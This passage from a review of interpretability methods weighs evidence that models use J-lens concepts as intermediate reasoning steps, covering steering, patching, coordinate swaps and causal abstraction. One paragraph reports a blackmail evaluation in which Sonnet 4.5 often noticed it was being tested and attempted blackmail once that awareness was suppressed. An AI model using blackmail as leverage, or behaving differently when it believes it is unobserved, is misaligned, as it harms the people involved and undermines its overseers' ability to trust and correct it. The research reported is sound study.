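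Necessity and sufficiency require separate experiments. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports both for models that reason by feeding vectors back into themselves instead of writing text. To test necessity, the researchers set one of six vectors to zero and counted how many answers changed. On school mathematics problems, around 10 to 20% of answers or more changed for several models, while on common-sense questions the figure was mostly below 10%. To test sufficiency, they stopped the reasoning after a given number of steps and made the model answer. After the first few steps, the models could answer most of the common-sense questions they could solve at all, but they needed all six steps for some mathematics problems.

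### Steering

Steering adds a concept to an activation:

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If adding "ant" to the spider prompt changes the answer to 6, then that amount of "ant" is sufficient to redirect the model. This does not show that the model used "spider" in the original run. It might respond to an animal that someone adds and still normally get from "webs" to 8 by another route.

A steering experiment needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length, because any large enough addition can change the answer. It also needs a control that adds an unrelated concept. If adding "violin" makes the model answer 6 as often as adding "ant" does, the effect isn't specific to ants.

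A further difficulty is that steering with a J-lens vector may simply make the model output a word, since the vector is constructed to make that word more likely. Gurnee and colleagues examined this by telling the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asking what it noticed. They added the vector for "lightning" while the model processed the request. The word appeared where the model reported the thought, but not earlier in its reply. The vector therefore made the concept available for a particular use rather than immediately forcing the model to output the word.

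### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the new value from another run instead of constructing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
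3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If the patch changes the answer, the saved activation was sufficient to change it, given everything else in the Colosseum run. Copying an activation from a normal run into an altered one tests whether it is enough to restore the normal answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation is necessary, by checking whether the model still gives the normal answer without it.

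The effect can also be partial. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure how much of the normal output a patch restores:

recovery = 1 − KL(normal, patched) / KL(normal, altered)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the altered run's predictions differ from the normal ones by 2.0, and the patch reduces this to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch moved the predictions further from the normal ones.

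A patch like this carries over everything in the activation, including the topic, the wording and possibly the answer. For the spider prompt, one useful control is to patch from a text that describes a spider in different words, which should leave the answer at 8. Patching from a text about an ant should change it to 6.

A more selective version replaces only the amount along one vector v of length 1. If h_A is the saved activation and h_B the one to be changed, the result is

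h_B' = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. This is called subspace patching, and it depends heavily on the choice of v.

### The coordinate swap

A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts within a single activation, so it needs no second run. Let v_s be the vector for the concept the model has, such as "spider", and v_t the vector for the replacement, such as "ant". Gurnee and colleagues put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

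c = V†h

h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V. V†h gives the coordinates of h, which are the amounts of v_s and v_t that add up to the closest approximation of h. The function σ swaps these two coordinates.

In a made-up example with three dimensions, suppose

v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (3, 0.8, 5).

Only v_t contributes to the second entry of h, so its amount must be 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. That much "ant" puts 0.6 into the first entry, which leaves 2.4 for "spider". The coordinates are therefore c = (2.4, 1), and the swap makes them (1, 2.4). The change to the activation is

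V(σ(c) − c) = −1.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.56, 1.12, 0)

so h' = (2.44, 1.92, 5). The third entry is untouched, as anything at right angles to both vectors would be.

The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two vectors. Measuring h along each vector separately would give 3 for "spider" and 2.44 for "ant", which counts the overlap twice.

The whole edit equals (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), where c_s and c_t are the two coordinates, so its size depends on how much more "spider" than "ant" the activation holds. If the activation holds little of either, the swap does almost nothing, whereas steering adds a fixed amount. Changing the answer to 6 with a swap is therefore better evidence that the model was using "spider" than changing it with steering. A failed swap is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the model may store the animal in a form that v_s captures poorly.

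If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, the new concept is sufficient to redirect the answer while the rest of the activation stays fixed. The old concept may not have been necessary, because "ant" might override another route that would have produced 8 without "spider". Useful controls are a change of the same size in random directions and a swap between two unrelated concepts, neither of which should produce 6. Replacing "spider" with "scorpion" is another useful control, and it should leave the answer unchanged because scorpions also have eight legs.

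### Clamping a coordinate to test mediation

Clamping holds a coordinate at its value from the unedited run while the researcher changes something else. If the change then loses its effect, the effect must have passed through the clamped coordinate.

Gurnee and colleagues needed this test because of an ambiguous result. They built a vector for each intermediate concept, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split the vector into two parts, a sum of a few J-lens vectors and the remainder. Swapping only the remainders of two concepts still changed the answer to the predicted one on 28% of 90 two-hop questions. The remainder might have affected the answer directly, or it might have led later layers to write the new concept along J-lens vectors, which then affected the answer.

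When the researchers clamped the original concept's J-lens coordinates, the figure fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through those coordinates.

This conclusion depends on what the clamp holds fixed. Clamping the answer itself would block nearly any effect, whichever route it took. The clamped set here included the concept's name and the words that made up the J-lens part of its vector. If "Beijing" were among the words for China, the clamp could directly block a change of answer on a question about capitals. Another control would be clamping an equal number of unrelated coordinates, since clamping parts of an activation can interfere with a computation in other ways.

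### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The tests so far examine one concept at a time. Causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues brought to neural networks, is used to test whether a whole algorithm describes what the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets it out formally. Researchers write the algorithm as a graph of variables, choose which part of the network should correspond to each variable, and check that matching changes to the variable and the network part have matching effects.

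For the spider prompt, the algorithm could be "work out which animal the text describes, then look up its number of legs". An interchange intervention sets the algorithm's animal variable to its value from a second prompt, about an ant, so the algorithm outputs 6. In the network, the researcher replaces the part of the activation that supposedly represents the animal with its value from the ant prompt. If the network also outputs 6, it agrees with the algorithm. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts, and the share of pairs where the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

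High accuracy is evidence of mediation, because the chosen part of the network then passes on information as the animal variable does in the algorithm. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that even a perfect score shows only that the algorithm faithfully describes how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Another algorithm might pass the same tests.

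Researchers rarely know beforehand where a network stores a variable. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger and colleagues, learns the location by gradient descent. It rotates the activation, replaces a fixed number of the rotated coordinates with those from the other run, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

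Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 using unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The intermediate variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero) reached about 70% accuracy. When they searched each of that layer's attention heads separately, every head scored 0%, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%. Testing components one at a time would have missed a variable that the network spreads across many of them.

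The search learns a direction from examples, so researchers have to test that direction on prompts that weren't used in training. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment that trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction only had to make the model return the second answer, so its success was not evidence of how the model looks up facts in general.

### Activations the network would never produce

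All these edits can create activations that never occur in normal use. Later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, so their response to anything else may be misleading. Setting an activation to zero is a crude example. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes doubled the strength of a swap, which in the worked example would change the coordinates from (2.4, 1) to (−0.4, 3.8). The activation would then contain a negative amount of "spider", which may not correspond to anything the model normally represents.

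General damage to the model is mostly a problem for ablation and other tests that count any change in the answer, because a damaged model also gives different answers. A change to one specific answer predicted in advance is much better evidence, since general damage would rarely make the model answer the spider prompt with exactly 6.

A control edit is informative only if it is as disruptive as the edit it is compared with. Removing a random direction may change an activation far less than removing an active concept would, because a typical activation has little along a random direction. The control therefore has to match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. In several experiments, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled the edits they compared to the same size.

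Taking values from real runs avoids the most obvious problems, but the resulting combination can be unusual. After a swap from "spider" to "ant", for example, other parts of the activation may still represent webs, silk and eight legs. Researchers can therefore check whether the effect also appears when the whole activation comes from one real run.

### Backup routes

An ablation can give a false negative, because a model that uses a concept can still answer correctly after the ablation removes it. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when an intervention disables one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can perform its function.

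Aswal and colleagues tested models that reason in vectors instead of text. One model solved 30.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, but 39.1% when they removed all its reasoning vectors, so the ablation suggested that the vectors hurt accuracy. They then ran the model on one problem with the reasoning vectors copied from another. This moved the output towards the other problem's answer more strongly than copying activations from that problem's text did. The vectors therefore had a large influence when present, even though the model could solve problems without them.

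An ablation that doesn't change the output therefore shows only that the concept wasn't necessary. To test whether the model was using it, researchers can replace the concept with a different one instead of removing it, since a backup that responds only to missing information may then stay inactive. They can also hold later components at their values from the normal run so that those components can't compensate, or ablate the suspected routes together. But freezing components creates an artificial condition, so agreement between several of these tests is more convincing than any one of them.

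### A vector that already contains the answer

The spider vector might contain some of "8", because texts about spiders often mention eight legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also remove some of "8" and add some of "6". The answer would change as predicted even if the model never looks up how many legs an animal has.

Swapping an intermediate concept might change a model's answer only because the swapped vector also encodes the new answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping intermediate concepts in some runs and answers in others, starting at different depths. If the encoded answer explained the effect, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. The swaps of intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits a model that first works out the intermediate concept and then uses it to find the answer.

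The comparison makes it unlikely that a hidden answer explains the whole effect, but the vector may still contain some of the answer. A useful second check is to try the same vectors with several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. A vector that isn't used as a concept could pass this check only if it contained the answers to all the questions and the model picked the right one each time, in which case it would work much like a representation of the country.

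### Dormant paths

Makelov and colleagues found that subspace patching can mislead, because a patch can produce the predicted change in the answer by switching on a path that the model doesn't normally use.

The paper's example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first also contains x but has no effect on the output, because its weight is 0. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

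Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run with input 5, whose hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Now patch along the vector (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, which combines the first two units. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference between both units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is again correct, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but only because the patch used a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally 0. This makes it look as if the patch found where the network stores x.

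Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2, on the sentences about Mary and John. Although earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, they used distributed alignment search to look for a direction there that encodes which name came first. They looked for another in the residual stream. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% is no change and anything over 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. They also patched each direction after removing the part that can't affect later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that can't directly affect three attention heads central to the task.

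| Patch | MLP: reduction in preference | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: reduction in preference | Residual stream: answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

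MLPs are especially vulnerable to this because much of their activation space has no effect on their output. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small compresses 3,072 numbers into 768 when it writes to the residual stream, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions unused. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect. This strongly suggests that the search can produce such a direction whether or not the model has learned to use it.

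#### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and use the toy network to show that the test for it can mislabel a genuine direction. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries x. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a component, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that the output weights map to zero. Without this component, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is lost. The test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2 would therefore count this direction as an illusion too.

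This happens because the activations a network produces usually differ in some directions that later layers don't read, so a direction that represents a variable well can include some of that variation. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in their toy network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating its hidden units could make the suspicious direction the one that carries x. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream.

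Wu and colleagues also think the result in GPT-2 is too weak to count as an example. The patch changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find the variable in the MLP. They add that measuring the strength of a preference can mislead. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, its preference has halved with no visible change in behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that a single component that removes half the preference matters, because several components often contribute to one answer.

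The reply shows that removing the unread part is not a reliable test by itself. But the result for the whole MLP activation doesn't depend on that test. Replacing one real MLP activation with another doesn't make the model's answer change to match. The learned direction is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-2 normally does the task, whether or not one calls it an illusion. Wu and colleagues agree that the MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names.

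This problem is less serious for coordinate swaps with J-lens vectors. Researchers make these swaps in the residual stream, which every earlier component at that position has to write to, and they don't train the vectors to change the answers being tested. But a swap also measures along some directions and writes along others. In a particular prompt, it could measure a trace of "spider" that has no effect on later layers, then write "ant" along a direction that does affect them. Patching whole activations from real runs is therefore a useful check here too.

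### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear, to map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, causal abstraction can match essentially any algorithm to any network.

The proof assumes that the network solves the task and that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text. It also assumes that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and each possible output has some activation that would lead to it. Finally, it assumes that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

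Since every input produces a unique activation, a complex enough map can identify the input and assign it whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. After an interchange, the map can turn the edited values into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the test is supposed to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

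Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They tried to match Pythia, a family of small language models, to an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. They measured this on examples they hadn't used to train the map, so testing on new examples does not solve the problem. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the trained model, and as the model trained, their accuracy rose roughly in step with its accuracy on the task.

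Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes the network stores concepts linearly. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps located the intermediate variables in the first two layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps found them in all three. The linear result might mean that the third layer no longer represents the variables, or that it represents them in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

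One safeguard is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the algorithm also fits that network, the fit provides little evidence about what the trained network has learned. Even linear methods need this control, because earlier studies sometimes found better-than-chance results on random networks.

J-lens swaps leave much less room for this kind of fitting, because the vectors come from averages over ordinary text and are fixed before the test begins. A researcher can still choose the layers and the strength of the swap. Choosing them on one set of questions and testing them on another would keep those choices from inflating the result.

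## Cases where changing the intermediate concept changes the answer

Researchers were looking for unstated steps in language models before the J-lens existed. In 2024, Yang and colleagues studied whether models look up the unstated fact in a two-hop question. Biran and colleagues worked on the same problem that year. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites them among the researchers who copied activations from later layers, or from simpler questions, into a model's early layers and found that the model then answered more multi-step questions correctly. This suggested that models normally find the unstated fact early and pass it on. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that a Claude model picks the rhyme for a line of verse before it writes the line.

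Gurnee and colleagues then used one method, the coordinate swap, to test several kinds of intermediate concept. Their experiments are the best evidence so far that some visible concepts are steps in the model's computation.

### Swapping one concept in one prompt

For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues first confirmed that the intermediate concept appeared in the J-lens in the middle layers. They then swapped it for another concept at every token position. Four of the prompts were:

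| Task | Swap | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Second line of a couplet, after "The soldier marched into the night," | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| The opposite of 小 (small), asked in Chinese | "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Repeat the last choice, A, or switch to B, after a happy outcome | "repeat" words for "switch" words | A | B |

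The couplet shows a concept affecting words that come before it. The J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. Without the swap, the line was "Prepared to face the coming fight." With "light" swapped in, the model wrote "morning" in place of "coming", and "morning" leads naturally into "light". If the "light" vector had only pushed the model to say "light", the last word would have changed and "coming" could have stayed. Nanda takes this to mean that the model both represents the rhyme word and works out what should come before it.

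In the choice task, the prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad. It asked the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, and then answer with one letter. The prompt mentions both strategies without saying which applies, but at the final full stop the J-lens strongly showed only the right one. Swapping the strategies changed the choice from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Nanda found this case particularly convincing and could not think of a good alternative explanation. Storing a strategy at a full stop would have no obvious use if the model were only predicting the next word.

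The Chinese example is weaker because "big" and 大 mean the same thing. Their vectors probably overlap, so swapping the English word may have changed the Chinese answer directly. Nanda raises this possibility but still thinks the evidence favours the view that the model represents such concepts in English by default.

To measure how often swaps work, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-hop prompts and replaced the true intermediate in each with a random concept from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fit the replacement became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On a separate set of 90 two-hop questions, they succeeded 60% of the time. The gap between Haiku and the larger models is only eight prompts and could be partly chance, but the success rates themselves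 are far too high to be chance.

The failures are harder to interpret, but some probably occurred because the J-lens vector captured the concept poorly. Many names take more than one token, and J-lens swaps work much less well for these. The template lens, which has a vector for each whole word, works about equally well for short and long names. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". They could not produce this change by swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the names.

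### Using the same swap for different questions

If "France" is a concept that many parts of a model use, replacing it with "China" should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". They made the same swap in each sentence, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

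The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap per question and 192 swaps in all. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The other 34 successes were month and animal swaps, and month swaps succeeded more often. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original correct answer, and the answer the swap was meant to produce often appeared lower in the model's ranking.

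Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues measured its presence as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. Swaps fail in these cases partly because they hardly change an activation that contains little of either concept. The low success rate for number words therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the concept of, say, "three". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

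These prompts contain the word "France", so it isn't strictly an intermediate concept. The experiment does support the claim, which the interpretation of the two-hop results depends on, that later layers look up facts using a vector the J-lens can find. It is also hard to explain the country results by saying that the vector already contains the answer, because the vector for "China" would then have to contain "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

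### Arithmetic with two intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. The natural way to solve this is to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, all three numbers start to rise about a third of the way through the network. At the final token, 21 reaches first place about 71% of the way through, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers.

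The researchers also checked this order without using the J-lens. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the first sum had that value and subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21. They then added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. Replacing 21 at around 71% of the network's depth changed the answer, but replacing it much earlier or later had no effect. Replacing 42 changed the answer at around 79%, and replacing 49 did so only in the last few layers.

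We would expect this if the model computes the numbers in sequence. Before the model has worked out the first sum, an added 30 would probably be overwritten or ignored. Once the model has used 21 to get 42, changing the 21 comes too late. Nanda notes that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the steps may be less distinct than they look, but considers the evidence strong because two different methods agree on the order.

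Further swaps on Sonnet 4.5, using J-lens vectors and the same calculation, tested what the model does with each number:

| Swap | Predicted calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | Predicted answer became likelier, but 49 stayed on top |
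| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The first two rows are the most informative. The researchers inserted 63 both times, but the answer depended on which number it replaced. In one case the model only added 7, and in the other it doubled 63 first. Because the vector for 63 was the same in both cases, an answer stored in it can't explain both results. Later layers must have performed different calculations on it.

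The table also shows that the model uses some numbers in a form the J-lens cannot reach. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition, 4 + 17, takes place outside the J-space. As in the experiment with number words, the swap failed or only partly worked for numbers stated in the prompt. It worked for 21 and 42, which the model had to compute. Only one calculation has been studied in this detail, so the resemblance between the two experiments could be a coincidence.

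### Whether the intermediate's vector contains the answer

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of intermediates take effect at earlier layers than swaps of answers. This is evidence against the concern described earlier, that a swap might work only because the "spider" vector contains some of "8". The comparison covers only the Sonnet 4.5 prompts where the swap had succeeded.

Nanda distinguishes two versions of the objection, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. In the simpler version, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" happen to point in similar directions, so swapping "France" would be a weaker way of swapping "Paris".

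In the other version, the model represents a general idea of Frenchness. Adding "is a country" to it gives "France", and adding "is a capital" gives "Paris". The model could derive Frenchness from "champagne" and "is a capital" from "capital", then add the two without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "China" would still change the answer to "Beijing", because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

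Both versions predict that swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, even in the layers before the model has worked out the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept worked considerably better in those layers, so Nanda rejects both versions for that model.

When Nanda and two students repeated the two-hop experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answers, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. Nanda's explanation is that Qwen could only manage easy questions, many of which involved pairs like France and Paris. If so, some models may need only one step for questions that seem to need two. This kind of shortcut seems less likely for the spider prompt, since it is hard to see how combining a general idea of spiders with "is a number" could produce "8". The arithmetic results are even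 harder to explain this way, because the same 63 led to two different answers.

### Whether the J-lens makes these results inevitable

Another objection is that the evidence is circular. A J-lens vector is built to make the model output a particular word, so researchers can't conclude that the lens has found the model's thoughts just because changing the vector changes the output.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar point in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026). Hoel mainly criticizes the comparison with theories of consciousness, but begins with the lens itself. Because the lens is built from average effects on the output, Hoel calls what it finds a kind of "smeared reportability". Hoel argues that most of the properties Gurnee and colleagues then discover, including a role in reasoning, naturally go along with being reportable.

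The objection applies well to some of the experiments. In one, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model said "Soccer", and after a swap it said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. This is a useful check that the vectors work, but the result is expected because each vector was chosen for its tendency to produce a particular word.

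The same objection is much weaker where the model never says the swapped word. The way the "ant" vector is built doesn't require it to produce "6" when the question is about legs, or a vector for "switch" to produce the letter B. For the calculation, the researchers also found the same order of steps using vectors they had made without the J-lens.

In another experiment, removing the vector for a word made the model more likely to say that word when it was supposed to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. For the 63 items the model got right both ways, they removed the vector for the implied concept from layers 38% to 54% of the way through the network. The model could still name the implied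 concept when asked to, but when it was supposed to avoid that concept, it gave it as the answer about five times as often as before. An edit of the same size that removed the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect.

Removing the "France" vector from later layers, 75% to 92% of the way through the model, made the answer "France" less likely, as expected if the vector only pushes the model towards saying "France". Removing it from earlier layers did not have this effect. In those layers, the model seems to use the concept to work out what it has to avoid.

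In all three Claude models, swaps using J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps using vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens, even though those two lenses predict the next word better. This also counts against the circular explanation, because if swaps worked simply by forcing words out, the other lenses' vectors should do at least as well. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing the vector from either of the other lenses. Part of the difference may only mean that the other vectors are less accurate in the middle layers, but a vector's link to the next word clearly isn't what makes a swap effective.

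Hoel's criticism is more persuasive for experiments where the model writes text before it acts. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs. Suppressing "fake" and similar words reduced this to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda points out that the edit may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that this change in the text would then have changed its later reasoning and behaviour. Nanda still expects the edit to have had some direct effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test. The questions about legs and sums avoid this problem, since the model answers them immediately.

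### Results in other models

Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiments on Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't open up, so replications on open models matter a great deal. Nanda had an early draft of the paper and describes its core claims as replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B. The individual results are more mixed than this suggests:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping an item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
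| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Two-hop questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The prompts that failed in Qwen, rhymes and arithmetic, provide some of the best evidence in Claude. Nanda suggests that the team may have made mistakes or that Qwen may be less capable. The team had to write new prompts suited to Qwen's level and did not spend long improving them. These explanations are reasonable, and a failed replication under such conditions is weak evidence against the original result. But it means the best evidence for multi-step reasoning with visible concepts still comes largely from one company's models.

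Nanda's team also found a new kind of concept in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised eggs as a source of nutrition. Across a small set of prompts, steering made the model recognise puns, verse and requests for wordplay less often.

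The evidence that Qwen uses these tokens is preliminary. Removing them or steering at a single position had little effect. The team had to steer at several positions, as strongly as they could while keeping the model coherent, and they chose prompts where the tokens were prominent. Nanda acknowledges that strong steering might just be damaging the model.

A smaller project, *JLence*, repeated the swap of "France" for "China" on open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9b, a single swap changed the most likely capital to Beijing, the language to Mandarin, the continent to Asia and the currency to the renminbi. As a control, *JLence* made the same edit in a prompt about Germany. If the edit affected only France, the answer should have stayed "Berlin". It did in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in Gemma-2-9b the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.72, and in the smallest model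 the probability of "Berlin" fell almost to zero. In those two models, the swap seems to have replaced something like "European country" rather than France. An answer that is correct for China therefore doesn't show how specific the replaced concept was.

#### Flags and capitals in models that take images

Huang and Wang tested intermediate concepts in models that accept images. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a flag and asked for the capital of the country, so the model had to recognise the country without reading its name. With a Canadian flag, the coordinate swap from "Canada" to "Australia" changed the model's answer about which country the flag represents, but the model still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the capital.

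Huang and Wang suggest that a concept that comes from an image is spread over more directions than one that comes from a word. For Canada, these include the directions for "Canadian" and "maple". They therefore selected a set of J-lens directions for each country and replaced the values along them with those from a run with the Australian flag. With 25 directions per country, the answer changed to "Canberra". Across the full set of flags, even five directions per country changed nearly every answer. About eight hand-picked directions per country, for different forms of its name, changed fewer than half.

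Another experiment used longer chains in 40 cases, such as going from a flag to a country, its capital and then the region that contains the capital. Replacing Canada with Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". When the model was asked for the code of an airport serving the capital, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer from Copenhagen's code to Singapore's instead of Kingston's. Editing both the country and the capital worked more often than editing the country alone.

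These results are weaker evidence for an intermediate step than the success rates suggest. The replacement values came from a run where the model answered the same question about the other flag, so that run also contained the new answer. Huang and Wang excluded the words for the answer when they selected directions, but the remaining directions could still overlap with the answer. They also edited every layer of the language model, including those where the answer is already present. The original coordinate swap is the stricter test because it takes nothing from a second run, and it left the capital unchanged in their Canadian example.

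Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needed the country directions. They replaced the values along these directions with those from a run on a plain grey image, which should remove the information about the country. Even with 35 directions, this disrupted only a small minority of the answers. Copying the values from a normal run into the grey-image run restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases, but the directions were both sufficient and necessary in only 15%. The model could usually get from the flag to the capital without the directions identified as the country. In all three model families studied, larger models depended on these directions less.

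#### Whether other models have the same layers

Gurnee and colleagues also claim that J-lens concepts influence the answer in this way only in a middle band of layers. To find the band, they compared layers in pairs by how the J-lens vectors for different words relate to one another. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three blocks, and the middle block ran from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

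Hoel considers the division into three blocks one of the few claims that the definition of the lens does not guarantee, because the researchers calculate the vectors separately for each layer. He cites someone else's analysis of open models that did not find three sharp blocks, but he is wary of relying on it too heavily because it is not an exact replication. Other results agree with it, however. Nanda found that the middle of Qwen looked like two or three overlapping bands, and Huang and Wang found that the vectors in Gemma 3 changed little over much of the network. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some of the layers made it look sharper.

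Three clear bands are therefore probably not a general feature of language models, but the swap results don't depend on them. For "spider" to be a step towards 8, the model has to use it before reaching the answer, whether or not the layers around it form a distinct block.

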